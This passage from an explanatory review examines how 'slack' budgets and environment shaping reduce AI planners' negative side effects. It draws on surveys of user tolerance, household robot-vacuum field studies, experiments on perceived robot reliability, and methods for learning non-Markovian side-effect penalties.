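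Saisubramanian and colleagues varied the slack from 0 to 25 per cent of the car's lowest expected cost, and the tolerance from 0 to 25 per cent of the original penalty. They found that increasing the slack was the most effective way to reduce the damage. A slack of 15 per cent reduced the penalty considerably once the tolerance was at least 15 per cent. This is puzzling, because an authority that tolerates more damage should stop sooner and leave more of it, and the researchers don't explain it. A slack of 25 per cent removed the side effects at every tolerance, but only when the authority considered every possible change. When it considered only four, the side effects fell but didn't disappear.

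Environment shaping has a clearer advantage when many vehicles use the same road, because one filled pothole helps every car that passes. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein simulated 10 to 300 cars, each with a slack of 25 per cent. Feedback to individual cars sometimes worked about as well when there were few cars, but it allowed up to 500 responses per car, or 150,000 for 300 cars.

To change the surroundings, the designer needs control over them and some idea of how the robot will react. A tenant, for example, may not be allowed to remove the carpet. A permanent change can also get in the way of other robots or later tasks, and the 2022 method doesn't account for either. Saisubramanian and colleagues add in their survey that shaping is unsuitable when the robot's model and policy change often. For example, a vase moved off the robot's current route could block a later one.

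### Who bears the cost

With slack, the person waiting for the box loses up to the agreed number of steps, and the owner of the rug puts up with whatever dirt remains. In a home, they may be the same person. On a road, the passenger loses time and a pedestrian gets wet, so a passenger who sets the slack alone has little reason to allow much. A weighted sum can put any amount of loss on either person, depending on the weight. A cap protects the pedestrian but puts no limit on the passenger's delay. With locked features, the user spends time answering questions, and the task may not get done.

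Environment shaping often moves much of the cost to the designer, such as a household that buys a sheet or an authority that repairs a road. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein suggest that an authority might lower the speed limit on a little-used road and fill the potholes on a busy one. With the costs in their simulation, traffic alone would not lead to that choice, because the authority would prefer the lower speed limit for any number of cars. If 100 cars each drive fast through the same four deep potholes, either measure removes 2,000 penalty points, but filling the potholes costs the authority 8 units and lowering the speed limit costs 2.

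If each car makes ten moves in that zone, the speed limit delays the drivers by 1,000 units of time in total, which the authority's calculation leaves out. Only their slack protects them. If it is less than ten units per car and no other route is quick enough, the procedure rejects the speed limit and the authority has to consider filling the potholes. If the slack is ten or more, the drivers bear the delay.

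## What did people say when asked about the trade-off?

Saisubramanian and colleagues chose a slack of 25 per cent for their pothole simulations because that amount had been enough to prevent the damage. The figure does not show how much slack passengers would accept. Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein had asked members of the public about that in *Understanding User Attitudes Towards Negative Side Effects of AI Systems* (2021).

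They presented this survey at CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction. The publication list of Saisubramanian's group at Oregon State University has it under Late-Breaking Work, a track for short reports on recent research. Saisubramanian's talk slides, mentioned earlier, also cover the four questions, and Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's paper on environment shaping gives percentages for the first three. The slides and the paper appear to describe the same surveys, although the number of valid responses for each system is 183 in the slides and 180 in the paper.

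### Who answered, and about what

The researchers recruited 500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. In a first questionnaire, they asked how familiar people were with AI systems and how well they knew English. They then invited 300 of them, all over 30, because earlier research had found older workers less likely to cheat on such surveys. One survey was about a household robot and the other about a self-driving car. The researchers threw out incomplete responses and any that took less than a minute, which is a weak check on attention. This left 180 responses for each system, or 60 per cent of the number invited.

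The household robot sprayed water on the wall while cleaning the floor. The car gave its passengers a bumpy ride by driving fast through potholes, and jolted them by braking hard at stop signs.

All three side effects in the survey fall on the user. The owner's own wall gets wet, and the passengers feel the bumps and jolts. In the puddle example, the car splashes a pedestrian instead. The survey therefore covers what people would put up with to protect their own comfort and property, and it doesn't show how long a passenger would wait to avoid splashing someone else.

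The table gives the percentages that Saisubramanian and Zilberstein report.

| Answer | Household robot (%) | Self-driving car (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to tolerate the side effect | 76.7 | 87.8 for potholes, 57.2 for hard braking |
| Tolerance score of 3 or more out of 5 | 66.1 | 75.0 |
| Trust unaffected | 52.2 | 50.6 |
| Trust may suffer if the side effects continue | 34.4 | 42.8 |
| Willing to install a protective device | 74.5 | 92.5 |
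| Willing to buy it, among those willing to install it | 64.4 at $10 | 62.0 at $50 |

With 180 responses, a percentage near 50 has a sampling error of about 7 points either way, and one near 90 has an error of 4 or 5. These figures assume a random sample, but the respondents were paid online workers over 30 who had passed a screening. Their answers may differ from those of people who buy robot vacuum cleaners by much more than 7 points, and a larger sample from the same website would not correct this.

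### Would they tolerate the damage?

For the first question in the slides, people rate their tolerance for side effects that are not safety-critical as low, medium or high. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein report the share of people willing to tolerate each side effect, and a separate score from 1 to 5 for each system.

The clearest result is that more people would tolerate the car's potholes than its hard braking. The percentages correspond to 158 and 103 people, so at least 55 accepted the potholes but refused the hard braking, far more than sampling error could produce. The researchers classed hard braking as relatively severe but not safety-critical. Some of those who refused it may have thought it was safety-critical, perhaps because they were thinking of the driver behind. If so, they were rejecting a kind of harm that slack is not meant for.

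Given this difference, a planner with too little slack to avoid both potholes and hard braking should give priority to braking gently. But the planner adds up penalties over a whole trip, so the penalties must also reflect whether one hard stop is worse than three potholes, which can't be determined from the percentages.

The scores for the household robot are harder to interpret. They average 3.06, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.2 either way. If people had chosen every score from 1 to 5 equally often, the average would have been 3, and 60 per cent would have given at least a 3. Both figures are within sampling error of the survey's results. The standard deviation, inferred from the published interval, is about 1.35, close to the 1.41 that equal choices would produce. People may really disagree this much about wet walls, or some of them may have clicked without much thought,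 and the summary figures fit either explanation. The scores for the car average 3.17, with a standard deviation of about 1.14, so they look less like random clicking. The difference between the two averages is too small to conclude that people are more tolerant of cars.

The results also depend on how the researchers asked. Although 138 people were willing to tolerate the wet wall, only 119 gave a tolerance score of 3 or more, so at least 19 said they would tolerate it but rated their tolerance at 1 or 2. Those answers can be consistent, because people can put up with something grudgingly, but a designer who wanted to know how many owners are "tolerant" could get 77 per cent or 66 per cent from the same group.

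Even a perfect measure of an owner's tolerance would not determine how much slack a planner should use. Halving every penalty leaves a slack planner's route unchanged, so the owner's tolerance affects the route only if it changes the slack. A tolerant owner might allow less slack because the dirt matters less, but a tolerant owner who is in no hurry might allow plenty.

### Would they still trust the system?

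For the second question, the slides list three levels of trust. People with high trust said side effects didn't affect their trust, those with medium trust said it would suffer if the system didn't adapt over time, and those with low trust didn't believe the system was capable. The published percentages for the first two levels leave out about 13 per cent of respondents for the household robot and 7 per cent for the car, who presumably chose the lowest level.

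Saisubramanian and Zilberstein conclude that reducing side effects is important for improving trust. About half of the respondents said their trust was unaffected, so the conclusion apparently doesn't hold for them. It fits the other half better. But all the respondents were predicting how they would feel about an imaginary robot, and they might feel differently after a month of cleaning the same wall.

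The middle group is the most relevant to slack. A system that learns penalties from experience has to do some damage before it learns what to avoid, and 34 per cent of respondents for the robot and 43 per cent for the car seem willing to allow that. It is unclear how long they would wait, since "over time" could mean three cleaning runs or three months.

Saisubramanian asked about trust because people who stop trusting a system may abandon it, even if it does the job better than a person would. Slack could also reduce trust, because an owner may think a robot taking a long detour is faulty. The published trust figures cover only side effects, so they don't show whether people would lose more trust in a robot that wets the wall or in one that takes twice as long to keep it dry.

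### Would they help, and would they pay?

The third question was whether people would help the system reduce its side effects. The slides mention three ways to help: giving feedback, marking the regions where the system can operate safely, and changing the surroundings. Saisubramanian reports that people were willing, and describes feedback as the simplest form of interaction. But people who agree to give feedback may expect to make only a few corrections, while the simulations described earlier allowed up to 7,000 queries.

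For changes to the surroundings there are percentages. The owner of the household robot could put up a protective sheet, and the owner of the car could install a sensor that detects potholes and limits the car's speed. About three quarters were willing to use the sheet and more than nine in ten to install the sensor. (The published figure of 92.5 per cent for the sensor would be 166.5 people out of 180, so it must be slightly off, or some people skipped the question.)

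Fewer people were willing to pay for the sheet or the sensor than to use them. Of those who would use the sheet, 64 per cent would buy it for $10 if the manufacturer didn't supply it. Of those who would install the sensor, 62 per cent would buy it for $50. That is about 48 per cent of all respondents for the sheet and 57 per cent for the sensor. Some people may have refused because they thought the manufacturer should pay for the fault, not because they valued dry walls at less than $10.

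These answers also qualify Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's conclusion that users generally tolerate mild side effects but "prefer to reduce them as much as possible". More than a third of the people who were happy to put up a sheet would not spend $10 on it, so there is a fairly low limit to what they would pay to reduce side effects. A slack planner reduces side effects as much as it can, and the survey gives little reason to think that owners want this.

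Unlike the sheet, which leaves the robot's work unchanged, the pothole sensor makes the car slower. Accepting it means losing some time in return for a smoother ride, which is very close to granting slack. The 92.5 per cent is therefore the best published figure on whether people accept the trade at all. It probably overstates their patience, because slowing down for a pothole takes a few seconds, and people may have thought of the sensor as a safety feature without considering the delay.

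### Would they accept a longer route?

The fourth question is directly about slack. Saisubramanian describes it as willingness to tolerate "bounded sub-optimal behavior", with a longer route as the example. The slides summarise the result as "Generally willing!" and add that the response was more positive for the car. They don't give percentages or specify how much longer the route would be. They also don't mention other forms of bounded suboptimal behaviour, such as taking longer to finish a job or leaving a patch of floor uncleaned.

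Saisubramanian explains the difference by noting that human drivers also take longer routes to avoid bumps, so the car's behavior is familiar. This is plausible, and researchers could easily test it by asking people whether they avoid rough roads themselves and checking whether those who do are more willing to let a car do it. The slides don't include this comparison.

Other explanations also fit the result. A passenger feels a pothole immediately, while a homeowner may not notice water on the wall until later, so people may mind the bumps more. A longer route may also make more sense for a car. A car can avoid potholes by taking a different road, but a robot that has to clean the floor beside a wall will reach that wall by any route. To keep the wall dry, the robot would have to work more slowly near it or leave a strip of floor dirty. People may not have seen how a longer route would help.

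The survey responses give some reason to doubt that people judge inefficiency only by how long they have to wait. If they did, the household robot should have had the more positive response, because an owner can be out while the robot takes an extra ten minutes, but a passenger has to sit through the whole detour. The evidence is weak because the slides don't give the size of the difference, and the two surveys also differed in the damage the detour would prevent.

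The respondents didn't lose any time by saying yes. They were judging robots and cars that existed only in a description, and the description can affect the answers. People who read an idealised account of a self-driving car say they are more willing to accept one than people who read a realistic account. Agreeing to a longer route also sounds reasonable and considerate, especially when nobody specifies the length, so it would be surprising if most people had refused any delay.

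### Can the answers set a budget?

The published answers suggest that many people would accept some slack, so a slack of zero is probably the wrong default for potholes. But a designer couldn't tell from them how much slack to allow the car, whether one extra minute or ten. In their 2021 overview of research on side effects, Saisubramanian and colleagues still ask how far a system should deviate from its best plan, and write that the answer requires feedback from users because it depends on their tolerance. In the 2022 paper that uses slack throughout, they cite the survey only as evidence that people are willing to modify their surroundings.

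The prices come closest to giving a usable number for slack. Suppose the $10 sheet lasts for 100 cleaning runs, so an owner who buys it pays 10 cents per run for a dry wall. If the same owner would pay $2 to have the robot finish an hour sooner, 10 cents is worth three minutes, and the robot could take at least three minutes longer per run to keep the wall dry. Only the $10 comes from the survey. The 100 runs and the $2 are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If an hour were worth only 20 cents to the owner, who may be at work while the robot cleans, the same sheet would justify an extra half hour per run.

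Researchers could set a slack budget more directly by asking people about specific delays. They might tell people that a cleaning run normally takes an hour and that the robot can keep the walls dry if it takes longer, then ask four groups whether they would accept an extra 5, 10, 20 or 40 minutes, with one delay per group. Suppose that 90, 75, 50 and 20 per cent accept. A slack of 10 minutes would suit three quarters of owners, and a slack of 20 minutes would suit half. The 15 per cent slack that Saisubramanian and colleagues used in their simulations would add 9 minutes to the hour.

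Such a survey would need more people. Dividing 180 respondents into four groups of 45 raises the sampling error for each group to about 15 points, so the difference between 75 and 50 per cent could be mostly chance. The researchers would also have to vary the damage, because an owner who allows 20 minutes to save the wallpaper may allow only 2 to save a tiled wall. Testing three levels of damage with each of the four delays would make twelve combinations, and keeping the error for each near 7 points would take more than 2,000 responses. The researchers could use fewer people by asking each about several combinations, as long as the respondents didn't tire of the questions.

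Oregon State University's publication list, which runs to 2025, has no title that suggests a second survey by the same group. Most of the later papers on side effects are about planning and learning methods. Among the work already discussed, the study of factory robots by Wilde and colleagues comes closer to measuring a budget, because its participants chose between specific paths. But their answers show how much they valued their own traffic rules, not how long they would wait to keep a wall dry.

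## Do people accept slow or unfinished work in practice?

Unlike the people who answered the 2021 survey, owners of robot vacuum cleaners have actually bought machines that are slow and miss parts of the floor. According to *Domestic Robots and the Dream of Automation*, 11 per cent of Danish households had one in 2020, so many people accept slow and patchy work if they get something in return. These owners have less vacuuming to do themselves, whereas slack would give them a cleaner rug or a drier wall. The robots in the household studies below were ordinary commercial models without a slack setting, so most of this evidence applies to slack only by analogy.

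### The owner's time and the machine's

Vaussard, Fink and colleagues, in *Lessons Learned from Robotic Vacuum Cleaners Entering in the Home Ecosystem*, ran seven commercial robots in a mock two-room flat of 15.5 square metres. The fastest took about 15 minutes, and they estimate that a person with an ordinary vacuum cleaner would need about 5. The robot therefore takes about three times as long, far more than the 15 per cent slack that Saisubramanian and colleagues used in some of their simulations, but its owner only has to press a button.

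Vrain, Bieser and Wilson, in *How home automation reshapes household time use and energy demand*, measured how long people and robots spent cleaning floors in ten British households over 15 to 18 months. With a robot, the combined cleaning time rose by 189 per cent on average, while the time people spent cleaning floors by hand fell by 45 per cent. If these averages described a single household that used to vacuum for 100 minutes a month, it would now vacuum for 55 minutes and the robot would run for 234, so the household would save one minute of its own time for about every five minutes the robot ran.

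At that rate, a few more minutes of running time to keep a wall dry would matter little if nobody were waiting for the robot to finish, but in many homes someone was waiting.

### Switching the robot off early

Fink, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Living with a Vacuum Cleaning Robot*, gave free Roombas to nine households around Lausanne, visited them over six months and had them keep cleaning diaries. By the end, three households used the robot routinely, four used it now and then, and two had stopped, though all nine had been interested in having one. The four occasional users wanted to keep theirs but said they wouldn't have bought one. Vaussard and colleagues drew on the same nine homes, so the two papers count as one household study.

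A third of the runs lasted 15 minutes or less, which Fink and colleagues attribute to people switching the robot off before it had finished. Some of those runs may have been long enough, since people used the robot most often in the kitchen, where there may only have been crumbs to pick up. But one mother ran it for five minutes in a spacious living room, carried it to another room and then found the living room only partly clean. These Roombas moved more or less at random, and in the mock flat, robots of that kind took on average at least three times as long as robots that built a map.

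Early switch-offs matter for slack because the limit on lost performance assumes that the robot completes its plan. Suppose a cleaning run normally takes 60 minutes and the robot adds 9 to work slowly along a wallpapered wall. If the owner switches it off after an hour, the floor is left unfinished rather than finished nine minutes late, and the owner may conclude that the robot can't do the job.

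Owners also judge the robot against a different baseline from the planner's. The planner measures slack from the best the robot can do, which owners never see. The Lausanne households compared the robot with their own vacuuming. They expected it to pass over each spot once and do a better job in less time, and Fink and colleagues found that most of them had trouble overcoming this expectation. Someone who used to vacuum a room in 20 minutes may be annoyed by a robot that takes 60, even if it has used none of its slack.

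Expectations may have affected who kept the robot. Before seeing it, members of the households that later adopted it rated it 4.5 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, while members of the two households that later gave it up rated it 5.7. Only 15 people gave usable ratings, and the five households could have differed in many other ways. Still, a manufacturer could easily tell buyers how long a careful run takes.

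### Floor that stays dirty

Missed spots annoyed the Lausanne participants, particularly in the middle of a room. Hertzum's three-week diary study, *Inferior, yet Transformative* (2024), compared robots with three types of manual vacuum cleaner and found that the robots did worse, or could not be used, on seven of nine surfaces. Yet the three households that adopted the Roomba accepted its incomplete work because it ran every day and they occasionally did the corners with a manual vacuum cleaner.

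A robot with half a square metre of slack could leave a strip of floor along the wall unmopped to keep the wallpaper dry. Its owner would then have to live with the dirt or mop the strip by hand. Mopping it takes longer than its size suggests, because fetching and putting away the mop takes as long for a small strip as for a whole room. Hertzum reports that robots appear to raise people's standards of cleanliness, so a strip that nobody noticed in the first month could become irritating by the sixth.

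A 71-year-old participant in Lausanne made a choice very close to granting slack. She was afraid that the robot would leave marks on her Persian carpets, so she ran it only in the kitchen and gave up robot cleaning in the rest of the house. Her choice is the most direct evidence on slack in these household studies, but she is only one person, and the unfinished work made little difference to her because a cleaner did most of the vacuuming. She also gave up more than she needed to, since a robot that could recognise the carpets and plan around them would have cleaned the floor between them.

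Other households accepted an unfinished job by keeping the robot out of the bathroom, where they feared wet spots would damage the machine. Bathrooms accounted for 35 per cent of manual vacuuming sessions but only 2 per cent of robot runs.

### Standing guard and moving the chairs

Six of the nine households were afraid to let the robot clean while they were out, especially if there were fragile objects on the floor. An owner who stays home to watch loses more time when the robot works slowly, and most participants found the noise annoying. If the robot's caution persuaded the owner to go out, a 69-minute run could inconvenience them less than a 60-minute run they stayed home to watch. But the owner would first have to believe that the robot was being careful, and its slow progress alone may not convince them.

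Owners also protected things by moving or covering them. One man put his coffee table on the sofa and moved his chairs out of the way before each run, and still did so after six months. A family bought covers for the cables in the living room. Most of these changes came in the first two weeks, and Fink and colleagues write that households generally didn't like adjusting their homes for the robot. The protective sheet that some people in the 2021 survey were willing to put up would have to be put up only once, whereas the chairs have to be moved before every run. Owners of newer robots still make such adjustments. *Ev Ortamında İç Mekan Bileşenlerine Yönelik Robot Süpürge Kullanıcılarının Müdahaleleri ve Beklentileri* (Zengin, 2026) studies what owners do about the furniture, carpets and thresholds that cause their robots trouble.

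One of the seven robots in the mock flat, the Philips HomeRun, did take time to avoid damage. It slowed down near obstacles, while others kept their speed until they touched them, and it hit a weighted dustbin less often than any other model. It also cleaned in narrower bands, and in all 11 of its runs it reached an awkward gap beside the sofa that two faster robots missed half the time. But it was the slowest of the four robots that built a map. Owners' reactions to this robot would be the nearest thing to a field test of slack, but Vaussard and colleagues had given the households only randomly moving Roombas, whose slowness annoyed them without preventing any damage.

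### After the first weeks

Reactions in the first few weeks are a poor guide to what people will put up with later. In *Robots in the Wild*, Sung, Christensen and Grinter (2009) gave Roombas to 30 households in Atlanta and asked them to tick which of 11 activities they did with the robot. Most households ticked "watch it for fun" after two weeks, but hardly any did after six months. One household went from ten activities to none, so it had stopped using the robot even for cleaning. At first, people enjoy watching a robot wander around the room, so they may not mind that it is slow.

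By the two-month visit, another participant in Atlanta had stopped noticing the robot and no longer kept track of when she used it, just as she didn't keep track of her refrigerator. An extra ten minutes might make no difference to an owner like her. *Domestic Robot Ecology* (Sung, Grinter and Christensen, 2010) used the same households to describe how people accept a robot in stages, from forming expectations to routine use. A manufacturer asking about slack would probably get the most useful answers from people who had reached routine use, but that sample would leave out those who had already lost patience.

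In Lausanne, ratings of the robot's usefulness peaked at 5.2 out of 7 just after the first try and fell to 4.2 after six months. The study can't show how much of the drop was due to slowness rather than other complaints, such as noise, missed dirt and carpets that the robot got stuck on.

### Does a slow robot look like a broken one?

All nine Lausanne households watched the robot closely at first, and most tried to work out how it chose its path. One family enjoyed not knowing, but the other eight called its behaviour "stupid" and "not understandable". One mother complained that the robot couldn't see where the dirt was and "always moves away from it". That robot moved at random, but one that avoided crumbs on a rug because its planner had predicted a stain could prompt the same complaint.

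Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, tested how viewers judge different kinds of robot failure. They showed 326 people videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in a bin. Before each video, participants bet $2 of their pay on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The score was this rating, counted as positive for a bet on the robot and negative for a bet on the coin, so it ranged from −5 to +5. The table gives the average change in score after one video. The last column covers videos in which the robot still put the bottle in the bin before the video ended.

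| What the robot did first | Video ended without success | Robot then succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Froze for 15 seconds | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Threw away a stapler | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Threw away a reusable flask | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| Nothing wrong | – | +1.31 |

Viewers lost a good deal of confidence in the robot when it froze and never finished its task, but there was no detectable loss when it froze and then finished. An owner who checks on the robot while it is halfway around a rug is in the same position as the viewers in the middle column, while an owner who comes home to find the box delivered is in the same position as those in the last column.

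The comparison between a freeze followed by success and a plain success is imprecise, however. The gap is 0.29 points in favour of the freeze, with a standard error of about 1, so the pause could have had a negative effect of well over a point without the experiment detecting it. The bets also paid out on success at any speed, so participants had no reason to mark a robot down for being slow unless they took slowness as a sign that it would fail next time. The experiment therefore gives some evidence about whether people mistake a pause for incompetence, but it didn't test how long they would wait.

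The results for wrong objects are more troubling for slack. A robot's score didn't fall when it threw away someone's useful flask, but it fell by about two and a half points when the robot froze, which did no damage. This is partly because 42 per cent of the people who saw the flask go into the bin thought the robot had done its job. It also matters that the flask wasn't theirs and that the bet was only about the bottle. The evidence that the kinds of failure differ at all is weak, because the planned comparison across all five narrowly missed the researchers' threshold after correction for multiple tests (0.068 against 0.05). If the pattern holds up, smooth and confident damage harms a robot's reputation less than harmless hesitation does. Makers who tuned their robots to look reliable would then have a reason to give them no slack.

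Viewers also tended to misread why the robot failed. Many said it had difficulty physically moving the bottle when it had actually frozen or picked up something else. Some attributed the marker in the mug to disobedience. An owner who sees a robot stop short of a rug might similarly suspect a worn wheel.

After two more videos in which the robot succeeded, 95 per cent of all participants favoured it over the coin with a confidence of at least 3. Those who had first seen an outright failure still gave it a lower score, 3.88 on average against 4.58 for the rest, but they had also seen one fewer success. Violette and colleagues conclude that people are lenient as long as the robot eventually succeeds, but note that their viewers could not intervene. A person in the room might stop the robot at the first odd movement and so never see a success that would restore their confidence. The Lausanne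 diaries suggest that many owners would do this.

### Telling the owner why

Vaussard and colleagues argue that robots should give their owners more information, on a small screen or a phone, such as where the robot intends to go, which areas it has cleaned and how long it still needs. They base this on the households' complaints and did not test it in the nine homes. This information would address the early switch-offs most directly, since an owner who sees "12 minutes left" has a reason to wait. It is less certain that the owner would also forgive a detour.

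A planner that uses slack has the information to explain specifically why it took a slower route. In the three-route room, it could tell the owner that going round the rug takes five extra steps and keeps the rug clean. This might make the detour less acceptable to an owner who doesn't mind the rug getting dirty and thinks five extra steps are too many. The explanation would still be useful, because the owner could then lower the slack instead of deciding that the robot is stupid.

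Research on repairing trust after mistakes is only partly relevant. Violette and colleagues list apologies, justifications and promises to do better among the techniques tested in earlier studies. A robot that apologises admits a fault, whereas one that explains a detour claims that there was none. The owner can't verify that explanation by looking at a clean rug, because the rug would also be clean if the robot had got lost. A detour also recurs on every run, while the failures in the betting experiment happened once. People may get used to it, or grow more irritated each time.

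A researcher could lend the same slow, careful robot to two groups of households, give only one group the explanation, and count how often each group switches the robot off before it finishes. This would measure whether people let the robot use the slack they had granted, which a rating does not.

### Longer trips by car

When a car takes a slower route, its passenger loses time too. Transport researchers price that time using the *value of travel time*, the amount a person would pay to shorten a trip by, say, an hour. For example, if this were $12 an hour, a smoother route that takes three minutes longer would be worth taking only if the passenger valued avoiding the bumps at more than 60 cents.

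Enam, Ardeshiri and colleagues estimated the value of saving travel time in automated vehicles from a 2019 survey of people in Chicago, who chose between described options. Cautious travellers valued saving time more than a model that ignored attitudes would predict, and enthusiasts valued it less. The passengers who presumably care most about careful driving would therefore also pay the most to shorten the trip. A designer who gave nervous passengers a large slack, assuming they would want it, could be making them sit longer in a car they don't like.

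Whether cautious people would accept a slower ride depends on why they would pay so much to shorten it. If they dislike each minute because the ride feels unsafe, gentler driving might make each minute less unpleasant, even though the trip takes longer. Suppose a nervous passenger would pay 30 cents to avoid each minute of a 20-minute trip, or $6 in total, and that smoother driving takes 22 minutes but lowers the figure to 25 cents. The total falls to $5.50, so the passenger is better off with the longer trip, although a measure of slack would include only the two extra minutes.

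The Chicago respondents, like those in the 2021 survey, were not bound by their answers, since nobody had to take the trip they chose. Their choices also concerned automated vehicles in general, not a car that slows down to avoid jolting or splashing someone. They are less direct evidence about slack than the findings about carpets in Lausanne, although both suggest that the same delay can matter little to one user and a lot to another. A value of travel time also covers only the people inside the car, not the drivers waiting behind it.

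## When does slack fail to prevent harm?

Even with plenty of slack, a system may still cause damage, such as a dirty rug, because its planner can only avoid damage it can predict. The extra time it takes may also cause harm, sometimes to people who had no say in granting the slack.

### When the robot cannot detect the rug

In the tests described earlier, the system had the features that predict the damage. Saisubramanian and colleagues also ran the tests without these features, which is arguably more realistic, since designers who leave dirt out of a robot's model may well leave out the type of floor too. In the box task, the system could learn only from whether it was pushing the box, and in the driving task only from its speed, with no information about puddles or pedestrians. It learned much less about the damage and was worse at avoiding it, both with human feedback and with exploration.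 The feedback can become contradictory, because the same action in what looks like the same state can be harmful one time and harmless another.

On the hypothetical ten-move road with three puddles, a full-speed trip incurs a penalty of 20, so a system that observes only its speed learns an average penalty of 2 for every fast move. With a slack of 3, it slows down for three moves, but it can't identify the ones with puddles. If it chooses at random, the expected penalty is still 14. A car that detects puddles would reduce the penalty to 0 with the same slack. In the three-route room, slack would have no effect. Every push has the same predicted penalty, so the direct route across the rug, which takes the fewest pushes, has the lowest predicted total.

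More feedback doesn't solve this, because it only makes the average more precise. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) presents a way to choose which states to ask a person about and in what form. That saves effort, but the robot still learns to predict damage from the features of its state.

Contradictory feedback can be a clue that a system is overlooking something relevant. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, simulated a robot that delivers packages on a campus and sometimes needs a person's approval or help. At first, the robot considered only whether a door was open and how busy a crosswalk was. The simulated person also considered the door's size, whether it opened by pushing or pulling, and visibility at the crosswalk. The robot might therefore get approval for half of the closed doors and a refusal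 for the other half, for no apparent reason.

If the robot has met a situation at least 30 times and still can't predict the answer, the program searches the robot's unused sensor data for a feature that correlates with the answers, such as door size. It adds the feature to the model if this improves predictions on data held back from training. When the deliveries varied, the robot eventually chose the best level of human involvement in nearly every state, while a robot with a fixed set of features improved by only a few percentage points. When the robot that could add features repeated a single delivery, it crossed only one street and never found the missing crosswalk feature.

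Basich and colleagues' procedure could reveal that the type of floor matters, though they didn't test side effects or slack. It requires a sensor that can tell a rug from bare floor and a person who answers consistently. In their simulation, 5 per cent of the answers were random. If the robot has no such sensor, the owner can still cover the rug.

### When the damage depends on the whole trip

A passenger may not mind one splash but object to several. Suppose one splash on a trip has a penalty of 0 and two have a total penalty of 10. A planner that gives every splash the same penalty p cannot match both values, because one splash requires p = 0 and two require 2p = 10.

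The designers could add a counter to the state, so that the second splash has a higher penalty than the first. But a counter that runs from 0 to 10 can make the planning problem eleven times as large, and the designers would have to know beforehand what to count.

*Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that learns what to keep track of.

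1. The system collects complete trips, each with a label that says whether the side effect was absent, mild or severe.
2. From these it learns a *finite-state controller*, a small machine that reads a trip step by step and moves between a fixed number of internal nodes. The current node serves as a memory, for example of how often the car has driven fast through a puddle. At the end of the trip, the controller outputs one of the three labels.
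3. The planner treats each combination of state and node as a separate state, so the same puddle can count differently depending on what happened before. It then solves a linear program with two kinds of limit. The total loss on the task must stay within the slack, and the expected frequency of each kind of side effect must stay below a threshold.

In the box task, dirtying up to 25 per cent of the rug counted as a mild side effect and anything more as severe. In the driving task, driving fast through puddles for more than 25 per cent of the route counted as mild, and doing so near a pedestrian counted as severe. After training on 75 trips for box pushing and 300 for driving, the controllers labelled about nine in ten new trips correctly. The researchers set the thresholds to zero. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 simulated trips that had a severe side effect.

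| Planner | Slack (% of task cost) | Box pushing | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest plan | none | 95 | 100 |
| 2015 model with perfect information on penalties | 25 | 95 | 99 |
| Planner with controller | 15 | no solution | 0 |
| Planner with controller | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Planner with controller | 25 | 0 | 0 |

The older model did just as badly when the researchers counted each harmful action separately, so its failure is little evidence about sequences. It failed because its per-step rule, at a discount factor of 0.99, allows only a hundredth of the slack in any one state. In a smaller test, the robot could protect the rug by losing 5 units to wrap the box, and the slack was exactly 5. The new planner wrapped the box, but the older one never did, even with perfect information about the damage, because it could lose only 0.05 units at a time.

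The box results are also a weak test of the controller's memory. A threshold of zero forbids even mild dirt, and one dirty cell counts as mild on a rug of up to 100 cells, so a planner that banned all contact with the rug would have done as well. The driving task depends more on memory, since the car is allowed to drive fast through a few puddles if nobody is near.

At 15 per cent slack, the planner found no plan for the box that met both the limit on damage and the limit on lost time. The designers would then have to relax one of these limits.

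Labelled trips are hard to collect, and later methods try to use simpler labels. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024) uses trips, or parts of trips, marked only as safe or unsafe. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) uses approvals and rejections of whole trips and works out how much each step contributed to a rejection. It multiplies the steps' contributions to get the probability that the trip is still acceptable, whereas ordinary penalties would be added up. But both methods learn from examples of unacceptable trips, so some damage has to happen first, at least in a simulator.

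### When the detour does damage too

The full detour keeps the rug clean, but it takes the robot over floor that the designers may not have modelled any better than they modelled the rug. The detour might pass a freshly painted wall or a sleeping dog.

The system is likely to know least about places far from its fastest route. In the 2022 method, people correct the robot while it follows its original plan, and exploration mostly stayed near the fastest route. A predicted penalty of 0 on the far side of the room could therefore mean either that the floor there is safe or that the data doesn't include the danger.

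Choosing the route with the lowest predicted penalty makes errors in the learned penalty more harmful. Suppose three detours each do damage of 5, but learning errors make the predicted penalties 8, 5 and 1. The planner takes the third detour and does damage of 5 instead of the predicted 1. More slack brings more routes within the limit, so the planner has more chances to pick one whose damage it underestimates.

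Protecting one person can also inconvenience another. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden that belongs to one of them. The owner loses 20 points when somebody walks through it. If the first agent's objective gives the owner's losses a weight of 1, the agent walks round the garden. With a weight of 10, it loses 50 points building a fence, and the third agent has to take the longer path as well.

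Slack can also fail when agents' detours interfere with each other. Two robots that each avoid a rug may block the same corridor, which neither robot's own model would predict. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) addresses such joint harm with a supervising program that penalizes the agents involved, but their assigned tasks still take priority.

Nobody seems to have measured how often a detour chosen with slack causes new damage. In their survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues say it is still an open question how to ensure that a remedy for one side effect doesn't introduce new risks. The obvious precaution is to treat the detour as a new plan, watch its first few runs and plan again if something goes wrong. If the furniture stays put and only a few routes fit within the slack, the robot should soon settle on the least harmful one. But someone has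 to keep watching after the robot has supposedly learned.

### When the time limit holds and the damage grows

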